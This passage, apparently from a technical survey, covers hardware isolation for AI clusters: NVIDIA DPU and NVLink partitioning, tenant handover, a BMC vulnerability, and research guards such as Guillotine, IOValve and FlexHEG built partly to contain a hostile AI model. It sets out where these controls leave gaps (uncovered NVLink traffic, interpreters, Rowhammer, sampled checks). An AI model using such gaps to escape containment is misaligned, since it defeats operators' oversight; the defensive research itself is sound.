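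A DPU also protects only the network traffic that passes through it or it controls. On the DGX B300, for example, the DPUs are separate from the network cards that serve the GPUs. Host software has traditionally configured the cards that link GPUs in different servers. BlueField Astra, part of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 system, gives the DPU dedicated connections to those cards. NVIDIA says this lets the DPU control all of a server's network traffic "for the first time". Earlier systems have to rely more on the network's switches and central management software to isolate GPUs in different servers from each other.

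### Separating tenants across a cluster

A large AI cluster usually has several networks, and isolating one does not isolate the others. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* describes separate mechanisms for three of these networks, not counting the management network, in clusters that NICo manages.

| Network | What it connects | What separates tenants | Where the control software runs |
|---|---|---|---|
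| Ethernet | Servers, storage and outside services | Separate routing tables | The DPU in each server |
| InfiniBand | Servers that work together on large jobs | Partition keys | A central subnet manager |
| NVLink | GPUs in the same server or rack | Groups of GPUs | A switch in the rack, in the newest systems |
| Management | BMCs, DPUs and the operator's systems | No tenant should have access | The operator's own servers |

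On Ethernet, NICo is designed to fail closed. If a server is between tenants or its configuration is unknown, the DPU keeps it on the operator's administrative network, away from all tenant traffic. NVIDIA also uses access lists to stop tenants' traffic from reaching the management networks.

#### InfiniBand

Many AI clusters connect their servers with InfiniBand, a fast network. A central program called the subnet manager gives each port one or more partition keys, which are numbers that identify the groups the port belongs to. Each packet carries a key, and according to NVIDIA, a port discards any packet it receives with an invalid key.

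A tenant's software can choose only among the partition keys the subnet manager has already assigned to its port. NVIDIA says a separate management key, held only by the subnet manager and the InfiniBand chips, protects the port's settings. Root access on the host therefore shouldn't let a tenant move a server into another group. Partition keys are labels and don't encrypt the data, although NVIDIA calls the resulting separation cryptographic.

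Operators can strengthen this by having switches check partition keys too, which adds a barrier outside the tenant's server. They can also choose between a basic and a hardened security profile for bare-metal clouds. The basic profile turns on partition keys. The hardened profile also protects the full set of management keys, limits which devices may join, and restricts how fast any server can send management messages. An operator with unfamiliar tenants has good reason to use the hardened profile, because partition keys are secure only if the system that assigns them is secure.

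The subnet manager must not run on a tenant's host. When a BlueField card is in DPU mode, NVIDIA requires the subnet manager to run on the card.

#### NVLink

NVLink needs strict separation because it lets GPUs in a group share memory directly. In NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, NVLink connects all 72 GPUs in a rack across 18 servers. NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* notes that the default partition lets every GPU communicate with every other, so an operator who rents the servers to different tenants has to change that partition.

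NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* shows how to divide a rack in two:

1. The administrator logs in to the rack's leader switch, which runs the control software.
2. The administrator deletes the default partition and creates two empty ones.
3. The administrator adds each GPU to one of the partitions, using its identity number or its position in the rack. Each partition ends up with 36 GPUs.
4. The administrator resets the GPUs or restarts the servers, because the GPUs otherwise keep reporting their old group.

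According to NVIDIA's switch manual, no communication path remains between GPUs in different partitions. A tenant with root access to a server can't change this with the server's own tools, because the settings are on the switch.

NVIDIA also suggests that many operators don't need NVLink partitions, since job-scheduling software and a memory-sharing service called IMEX often isolate workloads well enough. That may be reasonable for colleagues who share a cluster, but it is poor protection against a bare-metal tenant, because IMEX runs on the servers themselves and a tenant with root access could alter it.

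NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning* describes how NICo can set the partitions automatically on GB200 servers. A tenant asks for certain GPUs to be grouped, and NICo checks the request and instructs the switch. By default, a monitoring program compares the actual partitions with the intended ones every 60 seconds and corrects differences. To save work, it can limit full checks to every 10 minutes for racks whose records haven't changed. A wrong setting made directly on the switch could therefore go undetected for about 10 minutes.

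Smaller systems, with the NVLink switches inside one server, need a different arrangement. OpenNebula's *NVIDIA Fabric Manager (AF)* describes a model in which a privileged virtual machine controls the switches. Tenants' virtual machines receive GPUs but can't see the switches. The model needs a hypervisor, so it doesn't work on bare metal. A bare-metal tenant has no neighbours inside the server but may be able to control the switches, so the operator has to check them before the next rental.

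All these accounts of InfiniBand and NVLink isolation come from NVIDIA or from companies that use its products. They explain clearly who can change the settings but include no tests in which a hostile tenant tried to cross a partition.

### Handing a server to the next tenant

Between tenants, the operator has to remove data and undo any changes to the hardware. NICo's design starts from the principle that "The machine is untrustworthy", in the words of NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* sets out the handover:

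1. NICo restarts the server from a clean system image that contains a cleaning program called Scout.
2. It moves the server's DPUs back to the administrative network, waits for them to confirm the change, and releases the tenant's network resources.
3. If the operator has turned on measured boot, NICo checks the record of what firmware and software started.
4. Scout erases the drives, checks that the firmware has an order to overwrite the main memory, and cleans up the InfiniBand settings.
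5. NICo restarts the server through its BMC to apply any pending changes to the BIOS settings.
6. It checks the server's parts against its inventory and marks the server as ready.

The operator's checklist also requires the host's and DPUs' firmware to match the approved versions. If the main drives fail to erase, NICo keeps the server out of service.

Several of these checks prove less than they might seem to. For example, the memory check passes if a particular firmware setting is 1, which shows that the firmware is set to overwrite the memory, but not that the memory is empty. NVIDIA lets each operator decide whether to cut the mains power as well.

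Erasure of GPU memory is even less certain. *Key Capabilities* says that NICo erases this memory between tenants, but *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* lists no separate result for the step in Scout's report. An operator should confirm that it happens, because a tenant's model weights and prompts are most likely to be in GPU memory.

Firmware is the most important part of the handover for hardware control. Comparing version numbers would catch outdated firmware, but malicious firmware could report the expected number. Measured boot gives stronger evidence, but it is optional, and in NICo's permissive mode the results might not block the server's return. Rewriting all the firmware would give more assurance, but NVIDIA lists this as a manual step for operators whose rules require it. Signature checks on the devices make altered firmware less likely.

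*Key Capabilities* states that NICo never relies on reports from the host for security decisions, but Scout runs on the host and reports whether the drives are clean. The previous tenant's operating system is no longer running by then, but altered BIOS firmware could still interfere with Scout. This is a good reason to make the measured-boot check mandatory, because it comes before the cleaning. Nitro's order is safer because its controller verifies the firmware while the main processors are still in reset.

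Operators can also weaken the handover by using NICo's force-delete option, which is for servers that don't respond properly. By default, this option doesn't wait for the DPUs to confirm that they have left the tenant's network, so a DPU might continue to forward the former tenant's traffic. A normal release waits for this confirmation, but the confirmation doesn't cover InfiniBand or NVLink, which NICo cleans up separately.

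### When the BMC itself has a flaw

All of these designs need a part that can restart a server whose operating system is hostile or broken, and that part is often a BMC. In June 2025, CISA (2025) added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, a widely used BMC software, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first BMC vulnerability on the list, according to *A Historic First* by Eclypsium, the security company that disclosed the flaw.

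The flaw lets an attacker get past the BMC's login check. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* rates its severity 10 out of 10 and traces it to the Redfish Host Interface. Redfish is a standard way for software to manage servers, and the host interface is the part meant for software on the server itself. Censys also found management pages for this BMC software exposed to the internet. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* entry gives a deadline of 16 July 2025, three weeks after the listing, to fix the flaw or stop using the product.

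CISA's alert confirms that attackers have used the flaw but doesn't describe the attacks, so it isn't evidence that anyone has used it against AI servers or from a rented machine. It shows that an operator can't rely on a BMC's password to keep attackers out. The consequences depend on what other barriers separate the tenant from the BMC.

On an ordinary bare-metal server, the tenant's software may be able to reach the BMC over an internal link, and a faulty login check could then let the tenant take control of the BMC. The operator would need to disable or restrict that link. NICo's checklist for returning a server to service includes such restrictions.

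Nitro's security chip can limit the damage by blocking the path from the main processors to the BMC, so a tenant may never reach the faulty login check. If someone alters the BMC's firmware anyway, the Nitro controller should detect the change at the next reset, before the BMC starts. The controller can also reset the server through the security chip, so it doesn't depend entirely on a working BMC.

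An operator using BlueField has at least two BMCs to protect, one for the server and one on the card. Zero-trust mode keeps the host away from the card's management functions, but a flaw in the card's BMC could still let in an attacker who had reached the management network. In NVIDIA's example deployment, the cards' BMCs share a network segment with the servers that manage the cluster, so an intruder who took over one BMC might be able to attack those servers or other cards directly. Operators can reduce this risk by letting BMCs answer the management servers but blocking connections the BMCs start, much as AWS does with its Nitro Controllers.

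## Research designs that put the guard on separate hardware

Nitro and BlueField can protect a server's firmware and network connection, but a tenant's software still sends commands straight to the GPU. Three research designs from 2025 put guards in other places. Guillotine places one between the processor cores that run a model's software and every device, including GPUs. IOValve guards the network connection of a whole server. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, attach a guard to the accelerator.

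### Separate cores and memory in Guillotine

An ordinary server runs a virtual machine and its hypervisor on the same processor cores. Each leaves traces in a core's caches and other internal parts, so code running in one can learn about the other by timing its own operations. Mickens and colleagues want to prevent this because they assume that a hostile model will study the system that confines it to find a way to escape.

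Guillotine therefore divides the host's processors into model cores and hypervisor cores. After start-up, the model cores run only the model's software. They have their own memory and caches, and no wires connect them to the hypervisor's memory, so a wrong page-table entry on the model's side can't expose that memory. Similarly, a program limited to an Alveo card's user function has no address that leads to the flash memory.

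The hypervisor cores can use private control wires to pause a model core, read or change its memory while it is halted, run it one instruction at a time, wipe its caches or cut its power. The separation also removes some of the processor's complexity, such as the extra layer of page tables that normally keeps a virtual machine out of the hypervisor's memory. But the operator has to pay for cores and memory that do none of the model's work.

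The model's software can use a device only by request:

1. The model core writes its request into a region of memory that both sides can reach.
2. It sends an interrupt to a hypervisor core. A filter limits how often it can do this, so a flood of interrupts can't tie up the hypervisor.
3. The hypervisor core examines the request and decides whether it is reasonable.
4. If so, the hypervisor core commands the device itself and writes the result into the shared region.
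5. It interrupts the model core, which collects the result.

The hypervisor grants access to each device as a capability, the kind of permission token that μShell uses between circuits. It can also close every channel, leaving the model running but unable to send or receive anything. Mickens and colleagues rule out SR-IOV because virtual functions would let the model command a device without the hypervisor observing each exchange.

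On a server with GPU passthrough, root access in the virtual machine is enough to issue control commands to the GPU. In Guillotine, a model with root access on its own cores would still have to send the hypervisor a request to change the GPU's clocks, and the hypervisor could reject it.

The operator can also switch the machine off. The hypervisor cores and the administrators' console exchange regular signals. If either side stops receiving them, the system powers down all the cores and disconnects the cables. Any three of the seven administrators can tighten the isolation, but loosening it takes five.

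### Locking executable memory

Guillotine also stops the model from adding new code to its own cores. Once the approved software is in place, a hypervisor core configures the model core's memory management unit so that the model can neither create new executable pages nor write to existing ones.

Suppose the approved code fills addresses 0 to 999,999, and the memory management unit stores those limits. If the model writes a new program at address 5,000,000 and tries to run it, the core won't execute it because the address is outside the limits. The model can't get around this by editing the page table, because the unit rejects any entry that would make a page outside the limits executable. The unit also rejects entries that would let the model read the approved code as data rather than just run it.

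Mickens and colleagues compare this memory lock to how Apple protects its operating system kernels. They consider it simple to build, since the hardware only has to track where the permitted code starts and ends. The hypervisor cores lock their own memory in the same way.

The lock makes inspection more useful because the code that runs remains the code the operator examined. But an approved program may be an interpreter, which takes its instructions from ordinary data. For example, a Python interpreter could run a script the model had just written without needing a new executable page.

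The lock applies to the model cores but not to the GPU. A new GPU kernel would reach the GPU as part of a request, and the paper doesn't explain how the hypervisor would decide whether an unfamiliar kernel is reasonable. The operator could allow only approved kernels. Otherwise, inspecting them would be as difficult as on any other GPU server.

Jobs are easier to check when the accelerator does only one thing. A few numbers can describe a matrix multiplication completely, whereas a GPU kernel is a program with far more possible behaviours. *WADJET* (2026) describes a guard for an FPGA accelerator that multiplies matrices. A hardware gate is the only bus path from the processor to the accelerator's registers, and it passes nothing on until it has verified the whole job, so even the accelerator's own driver can't submit an unapproved one. The gate fixes which addresses the accelerator reads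 and writes, but it doesn't stop other software from changing the data stored there.

### The cost of sending GPU work through the guard

On an ordinary server, a program tells the GPU that work is ready by writing directly to its doorbell register. Guillotine puts privileged software back into that path and adds an interrupt in each direction.

Mickens and colleagues report no prototype and don't measure the cost of this design. They say only that Guillotine makes a model more expensive to operate. They suggest that governments could compensate companies that use it by reducing their legal liability.

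The delay would depend heavily on how many requests the software makes. Suppose a model needs 500 GPU requests to produce one word, and the guard adds 10 microseconds to each. That adds 5 milliseconds per word, so a word that took 20 milliseconds would take 25% longer. If the software combined 50 commands in each request, it would make only 10 requests per word, and the added delay would fall to 0.1 milliseconds, but the hypervisor would also need time to examine the 50 commands in each request.

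Most of the arithmetic would still run at full speed inside the GPU. Traffic between GPUs is a bigger uncertainty, because the paper doesn't discuss whether data on NVLink would have to pass through the hypervisor. If that data did have to pass through it, the slowdown could be much greater.

Guillotine also seems to move the GPU driver into the trusted computing base, since the hypervisor cores command the GPU. Guillotine would keep the model cores away from the driver, but a hostile GPU kernel might still attack it through data the driver doesn't check, as in the GPUBreach attack. The design would need an IOMMU and careful checks in the driver, and the paper describes neither.

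### IOValve's guard on a network card

Lee, Drean and colleagues (2025) go further in *IOValve* and build their guard. The four researchers, from Microsoft Research, MIT and Princeton, presented the work at the ACM CCS security conference in October 2025.

IOValve is for customers who want to process confidential data with software they don't trust. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model on secret documents may depend on many outside libraries, any of which could contain a backdoor. In IOValve's threat model, any software on the host may be hostile, including the operating system. The cloud provider's software and network switches are also untrusted, but its hardware and physical security are trusted. IOValve is meant only to stop the data from leaking, so hostile software may still spoil the results or halt the job.

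The guard runs on a DPU, which must be the server's only network device. The prototype uses a BlueField card in zero-trust mode, so the card ignores administrative commands from the host. In the design, the customer loads the guard software onto the card and checks the card's attestation. The card then resets the host through the BMC and boots it from a system image the customer supplies. After that, the card allows only encrypted traffic with the customer's own machines and other servers the customer has named.

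Encryption alone isn't enough, because hostile software could send a hidden message by varying permitted traffic. For example, a long gap between packets could stand for 1 and a short gap for 0, and anyone watching the network could read the message. IOValve removes such patterns:

1. Software on the host places data in a buffer in host memory.
2. The card checks the buffer at regular intervals and copies any new data into its own memory by DMA. The host can't start this transfer or reach the card's memory.
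3. The card pads the data to a fixed size.
4. It encrypts and sends one block at each fixed interval. If no data is waiting, it sends a dummy block.
5. The receiving card discards dummy blocks and copies real data to its own host.

Someone watching the network sees encrypted blocks of the same size at the same intervals, whatever the host is doing.

Lee and colleagues considered two other places for the guard. A separate box on the network would normally serve several servers under the cloud provider's control. A software guard on the host would share processors with the software it was meant to restrain, and that software could leak data through the shared hardware.

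### What the IOValve tests found

The prototype consists of two servers joined by a 100-gigabit-per-second cable. Each has a BlueField-3 card and one NVIDIA Tesla P40, an older data-centre GPU with 24 GB of memory.

In one test, Lee and colleagues overloaded the host's memory to see whether this changed the timing of network traffic. When the network card sent data from host memory, the average delay rose from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds, a 44% increase that an outsider could easily detect. When it sent data from its own memory, as IOValve does, the delay barely changed, from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds. Overloading the PCIe link increased the delay by 20% when the card sent from host memory and by 0.85% when it sent from its own.

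This is good evidence for keeping the buffer on the card. However, the team ran the tests without IOValve's regular copying and sending, which would have hidden the effect they wanted to measure. The tests therefore don't check the complete system for leaks.

The team also compared IOValve's speed with that of NVIDIA's usual communication software:

| Test | Result with IOValve |
|---|---|
| Delay for one message | 77% to 2.8 times higher |
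| Network throughput | 16.8–39.1% lower |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters | 2.1–4.1% more time |
| Answering prompts in batches with the smaller Llama 3 model | 0.2–8.5% lower throughput |
| Training and fine-tuning a molecular model | 3.4% and 5.1% more time |

The applications slowed down much less than the network because they spent most of their time computing. Faster GPUs spend less time computing, so the slowdown may be larger on them. Suppose a job spends 90 minutes computing and 10 minutes exchanging data, and the guard makes the exchanges take 30% longer. The job then takes 103 minutes instead of 100. With GPUs ten times as fast and the same network, it would take 22 minutes instead of 19, an increase of about 16%. Current AI clusters use GPUs far faster than the P40, so the slowdowns of a few per cent may not apply to them.

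With IOValve, small messages waste much of each fixed-size block, which holds 256 KB by default. Lee and colleagues consider IOValve less suitable for chatbots because the length of questions and answers is hard to predict. It also requires bare-metal servers, and the two test servers had no direct connection between the GPU and the network card. To use IOValve on a DGX B300, an operator would have to remove the eight network cards that serve the GPUs or put a guard on each one.

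The part of the guard that runs on the card has just under 2,000 lines of code, but that figure excludes external libraries and the card's Linux system and firmware, all of which belong in the trusted computing base.

Among hardware controls, IOValve mainly protects the network settings and the ability to restart the server. The host's software still has root access and commands the GPU directly. Nitro's security chip can block the host's internal link to the BMC, but the paper doesn't describe IOValve doing so.

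### An interlock on the accelerator's data path

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving the guard to the accelerator. The design, called FlexHEG, would add a guarantee processor, which checks how the accelerator is used, and an enclosure that protects it from tampering. The idea goes back at least to August 2024, when *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described an early version.

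The suspected attacker is the accelerator's owner, such as a company or government that might secretly break an agreement about AI development. The owner may have physical access to the chips, which IOValve's threat model rules out.

In *Part II*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a version called an interlock, in which all data and instructions must pass through the guard to enter the accelerator. The guarantee processor can monitor or block this traffic without relying on the accelerator's own reports. The guard's designers don't need to understand or trust the accelerator's internal circuits, which would make it easier to adapt the guard to new chips and reduce how much manufacturers have to share about their designs.

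The closer the interlock is to the chip, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much work it would take to encrypt the traffic on an H100:

| Connection | Data per second | Encryption work, as a share of the GPU's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| GPU to its own memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
| NVLink | 900 GB | 3% |
| PCIe | 128 GB | 0.5% |

One estimate of the encryption workload is based on about 75 operations per byte and a GPU that can perform 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. Encrypting NVLink traffic at 900 × 10^9 bytes per second would then use 900 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15), or about 3%, of the GPU's processing capacity. This estimate is rough, and dedicated encryption circuits might do better. An easier version of the interlock would read the traffic from a buffer and leave encryption to other hardware.

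Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outside developers to add an interlock, because they could replace the card without redesigning the accelerator. But cloud companies already have their own network hardware and protocols, which would be costly to replace. A guard on the network card also wouldn't receive traffic that stays inside the server. It could read the GPU's memory by DMA, although a skilled attacker might be able to falsify the data it reads.

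### Verifying use and containing a workload

FlexHEGs are meant to let the owner make claims about past or future computing that others can verify. They are not meant to contain a dangerous workload, though an interlock might seem well suited to that. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, see their most distinctive advantages in international governance. For instance, a country could show that a training run stayed below an agreed limit without revealing the model.

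To support such a claim, each interlock would count its accelerator's operations and attach a log to any data it sends. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's log now lists 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B, a total of 3,000. A single running total would count A's 2,000 operations twice and reach 5,000. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a log covering a million accelerators would take only about 30 MB.

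Recording operations as they happen also avoids the limits that Rice's theorem places on inspecting programs in advance. The guarantee processor doesn't have to predict which path a program will take, because it logs what the program did. It could recompute a random sample of the accelerator's results to catch false records.

Random checks are much better at verifying long training runs than at stopping a single harmful action. If the guarantee processor checks 1% of results, a developer who falsified 1,000 of them would have a 99.996% chance of getting caught. But a workload that needed only one forbidden operation to gain hardware control would escape the check 99% of the time.

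Some flexHEG features could help with containment. The guarantee processor could issue encryption keys so that an accelerator could exchange data only with approved partners, which would limit how far a workload could spread. It could also block an accelerator from operating without a current licence. A group of parties would have to approve changes to the processor's rules, so no single owner could remove the limits. But none of these features would by itself prevent a GPU kernel from exploiting a flaw inside its own accelerator.

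The enclosure matters mainly because the owner has physical access to the hardware. It could reveal tampering, or detect a break in a mesh of conductors and destroy the chip with a voltage surge. Petrie and Aarne say state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures. A sealed enclosure also has to release up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and it makes repairs difficult. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and the company attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare accelerators inside each enclosure. An operator worried only about the workload could probably rely on ordinary data-centre security instead.

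FlexHEGs are still at an early stage. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post, reports funding of about $4 million and a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024. The only prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power use, which is much simpler than acting as an interlock. They estimate that an outside group would need $10 million to $100 million to develop a full version, with deployment in two to four years if it proved easy to integrate. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls for a publicly backed research programme to build the technology.

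### Speed and blind spots

| | Guillotine | IOValve | FlexHEG interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the guard sits | On separate processor cores, between the model's cores and all devices | On a DPU, between the server and the network | On the accelerator's data path |
| Suspected attacker | The AI model | All software on the host, and the cloud provider's software | The accelerator's owner |
| What it can block | New code on the model's cores and any device request | Unapproved network traffic and hidden signals in its timing | Data or instructions that break agreed rules |
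| What it must trust | The hypervisor, its chips and probably the GPU driver | The DPU, its software and the provider's physical security | The guarantee processor, its keys and the enclosure |
| What the designers have built | No reported prototype | A tested prototype with two servers | An early prototype, but no reported interlock |

The main objection to these designs is that a guard on the data path slows the system down and can check only the traffic that crosses it. IOValve's results answer the concern about speed well for network traffic, at least on older GPUs. *SADRA* (2026), a design for controlling access to shared computing resources, adds that a programmable network card can run permission checks in fixed circuits, which puts an upper limit on the delay however busy the host is. Neither result covers GPU commands or traffic between a GPU and its memory, so it remains uncertain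 how much Guillotine or an interlock close to the chip would slow the system.

The designs differ on the second part. IOValve is meant only to stop data from leaving, so it doesn't need access to the server's internals. Petrie and Aarne propose combining the interlock with direct reads of the accelerator's memory. Guillotine's hypervisor can pause the model cores and read their memory, though the paper describes no similar access to the GPU's memory.

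The blind spots matter less for hardware control that lies outside the accelerator. To protect the server's firmware, for example, a guard only has to block the path to the chip that stores it, without processing the model's arithmetic. But a GPU's page tables and control processors are on the GPU's side of the guard. A Rowhammer attack on those page tables uses ordinary accesses to GPU memory, which never cross a guard on the network or the PCIe link, so an operator would still need ECC and the GPU's own access limits.

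A guard also has to cover every route out. *Airlock* (2026), which describes a sandbox for AI agents, proposes moving its network and file rules onto a DPU in future, provided no other path bypasses them. That condition is hard to meet in large AI systems. In a GB200 NVL72 rack, for example, a guard on each server's network card would miss the NVLink traffic between servers.

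## What attestation and formal proof can show about the boundary

A guard protects hardware control only if it runs the software its designers intended and that software works correctly. Attestation gives evidence about which software started, and formal proof can show whether that software works correctly.

### How attestation works

Attestation relies on hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file changes even slightly. The usual sequence is:

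1. When a device powers on, it first runs a small piece of code that nobody can change. This code hashes the next stage of firmware before starting it.
2. Each stage hashes the one after it. The device combines each new hash with the earlier result and keeps the combined value in a protected register.
3. Someone who wants to check the device, called the verifier, sends it a fresh random number as a challenge.
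4. The device signs the combined value and the challenge with a private key that never leaves it.
5. The verifier checks that the signature comes from a genuine device, that the report contains the right challenge, and that the combined value matches the expected one.

Suppose three stages have the hashes 12, 45 and 7. The device's register starts at 0. At each stage, the device multiplies the register's value by 31, adds the new hash and keeps the last three digits. The register goes from 12 to 417 to 934. If someone alters the second stage so that its hash becomes 46, the register ends at 965 and the verifier rejects the device. Real devices use much longer hashes and a method that makes it impractical to find altered firmware with the same result. The challenge prevents an attacker from reusing a report that the device signed before the change.

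*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes ITX, a system that adds attestation to Graphcore's Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), an AI chip. ITX uses a separate security chip on the same board as the IPU. When this security chip first starts, it generates a random secret that even the manufacturer never sees. It derives its signing key from the secret and the hashes of its firmware, so altered firmware would get a different key.

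The ITX report also covers the IPU's configuration registers, which the security chip reads before a job begins. Including them matters for hardware control because a device can run approved firmware with unsafe settings.

### What a matching report leaves open

A matching attestation report shows that the device started code the verifier expected, but that code may still have flaws. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper on running AI models without exposing them or their users' data, describes an attack in which the attacker starts an old, officially approved program with a known flaw. The report is genuine, so a key server that still accepts the old version releases the key to the model's weights. To prevent this, the verifier has to withdraw approval from each version as its flaws are discovered.

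The verifier also needs a reliable way to get the expected value. Auditing the source code isn't enough if whoever compiles it can add something to the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code and they check that the resulting files are identical. If that isn't possible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source code.

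Attestation normally describes only how a device started. If an attacker exploits a flaw an hour later, the start-up hashes don't change. An attestation report also covers only the components that have been hashed. An operator checking a bare-metal server between tenants would need evidence about dozens of components.

### What the Nitro Isolation Engine controls

Testing checks a program in selected cases, while a formal proof covers every case that its mathematical model allows. AWS has used formal proof on the Nitro Isolation Engine, the part of its hypervisor that keeps virtual machines apart. InfoQ (2026) reported the engine's release in June on servers with Graviton5, AWS's newest general-purpose processor.

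Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains why AWS moved isolation into a small, separate program called the isolation engine. Proving isolation for the whole Nitro Hypervisor would be much harder because it also contains device drivers and AWS-specific features. The rest of the hypervisor still determines which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it can no longer access their memory directly. It must send requests to the engine, which checks each one.

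*AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) says that the engine controls all access to virtual machines' memory, processor registers and input/output devices. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) says that its most important job is to control the stage-two translation tables, a second layer of page tables beneath those of the tenant's operating system.

Suppose a tenant's page table maps a program's page 5 to page 20 of the virtual machine's memory, and the stage-two table maps page 20 to frame 3,020 of the server's real memory. A tenant with root access can rewrite the first table, but only the engine can write the second. If another tenant's memory starts at frame 5,000, the first tenant can't reach it as long as no entry in the first tenant's stage-two table points into that memory.

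### What AWS proved

| Property | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Memory safety | Errors such as reading or writing beyond the end of a buffer |
| Absence of run-time errors | Operations that would make the engine stop unexpectedly |
| Functional correctness | Any difference between what the code does and what its specification requires |
| Confidentiality | An observer learning a virtual machine's private data, except where the specification permits it |
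| Integrity | Operations on one virtual machine changing another's private data |

For the first three properties, AWS wrote a contract for each operation that describes what must be true before the operation starts and what will be true when it ends. Suppose an operation adds two numbers and has room for a result of up to 255. If the contract limits each number to 100, the sum can't exceed 200 and the proof succeeds. If it allows numbers up to 200, the sum could reach 400 and the proof fails, even if no test ever used such large numbers.

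One of the real contracts covers a virtual processor that asks the engine to turn it on. The processor must already be on to make the request, so the contract requires the engine to return a particular error code and change nothing else.

Confidentiality needs a different method because it concerns what someone could infer. Amazon Science explains it with two machines, each with a public register and a private one. Suppose both public registers contain 0, but one private register contains 0 and the other contains 1. An observer who can read only the public registers can't tell the machines apart. If a program then sets the public register to 1 whenever the private one contains 1, the observer can tell them apart and learn the private values. AWS proved that, apart from permitted disclosures, the operations covered never make two indistinguishable states distinguishable.

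The models and proofs come to about 330,000 lines, up from 260,000 in December 2025. AWS wrote them for Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that an ordinary laptop could check about a quarter of a million lines in half an hour. Much of the text describes the processor, the code and the required properties.

AWS had to design the engine for proof from the start. It wrote the engine in a restricted version of the programming language Rust, without features that are hard to reason about. It used other tools to prove that the locks coordinating work on several processor cores at once are correct.

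Working on such proofs can reveal faults that ordinary engineering misses. In *TickTock*, Rindisbacher, Johnson and colleagues set out to verify isolation in Tock, an operating system already used on small devices. They found several bugs that broke it, many of which would have let a malicious application take over the whole system. This supports verifying other software that enforces isolation, including Guillotine's hypervisor, for which Mickens and colleagues also want a formal proof.

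### What the proof assumes

AWS's proof assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. The proof covers the engine's source code, but the processor runs the machine code compiled from it, so a compiler error could introduce a flaw that isn't in the source.

The proof also assumes that the real Graviton5 chip behaves as its mathematical description specifies. The Rowhammer attacks on GPUs show how a hardware assumption can fail, because a memory fault can change a page-table entry that software wrote correctly. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* makes a similar point about seL4, an operating system kernel with its own formal proof. It gives cosmic rays as an example and concludes that even a mathematical proof offers no absolute guarantees about the physical world.

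Isabelle/HOL can establish that the code meets the specification, but people still have to decide whether the specification covers everything customers need from isolation. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. Since software has already checked the logical steps, reviewers could concentrate on the specification and the assumptions.

### GPUs and the limits of the proof

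The published list of what the proof covers omits the management of PCI devices, which include GPUs. Chong, Dockins and colleagues write in a 2026 conference abstract that the proof covers the main operations for managing virtual machines, power management inside them, various utility operations, and part of the engine's response when hardware refuses an access. They plan to add PCI device management and virtual interrupt handling.

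AWS's narrower descriptions are a better guide to what it has proved than its broader statements. Mulligan wrote in December 2025 that the engine "behaves as specified for all operations", and the abstract uses similar words before giving the narrower list. Saidi also limits current coverage to the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine.

Even if the main processors' stage-two tables are correct, a mistake in setting up the IOMMU could let one tenant's GPU access another tenant's memory.

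Proving the device management correct would help with this problem, but the proof wouldn't cover the GPU's own page tables, firmware and driver, which are outside the engine.

Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, states that confidentiality extends to AI accelerators "by design", but describes the formal proof only in terms of isolation between virtual machines. AWSInsider (2024) lists encrypting all externally accessible links between accelerators as one of AWS's goals for AI workloads. Both statements describe the intended design, and the proof doesn't establish either of them.

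### Protecting a workload without trusting the host

Confidential computing uses attestation to protect a workload from the machine's operator. NVIDIA's version depends on a protected virtual machine on the host. Three research designs instead trust the accelerator alone and treat everything on the host as hostile.

#### ITX

To prepare for an ITX job, the security chip switches the IPU into a trusted mode in which the host can't access the IPU's memory or configuration registers. The security chip then wipes that memory and issues the attestation report. The job's owners check the report before they send their encryption keys to the security chip. Once the job starts, circuits on the IPU decrypt code and data as they arrive and encrypt the results as they leave. The IPU can leave trusted mode only through a reset that wipes its keys and memory.

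In tests on standard AI training jobs, ITX added less than 5% to the running time, and its circuits took up less than 1% of the chip. The overhead is low partly because of the IPU's unusual design. The IPU keeps its working data in about 900 MB of on-chip memory, so it doesn't have to encrypt each access, and the compiler fixes every data transfer in advance.

The prototype left the links between IPUs unencrypted and put the security chip outside the IPU, so someone with physical access could attack those links or the connection between the security chip and the IPU. Vaswani and colleagues say that later chips could remove both weaknesses.

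#### Ascend-CC and GuardAIn

Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, obtained similar protection on Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator by changing its firmware and other software, without adding hardware. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, in *GUARDAIN*, describe a later version, which works like this:

1. The host copies the encrypted model and the user's encrypted data into the accelerator's memory.
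2. When the host orders the model to run, the accelerator removes the mappings that let the host reach that memory.
3. The accelerator checks that the host has submitted the approved programs in the approved order.
4. It decrypts the model and data, and runs the model.
5. It encrypts the result, erases the user's input, and lets the host collect the encrypted result.

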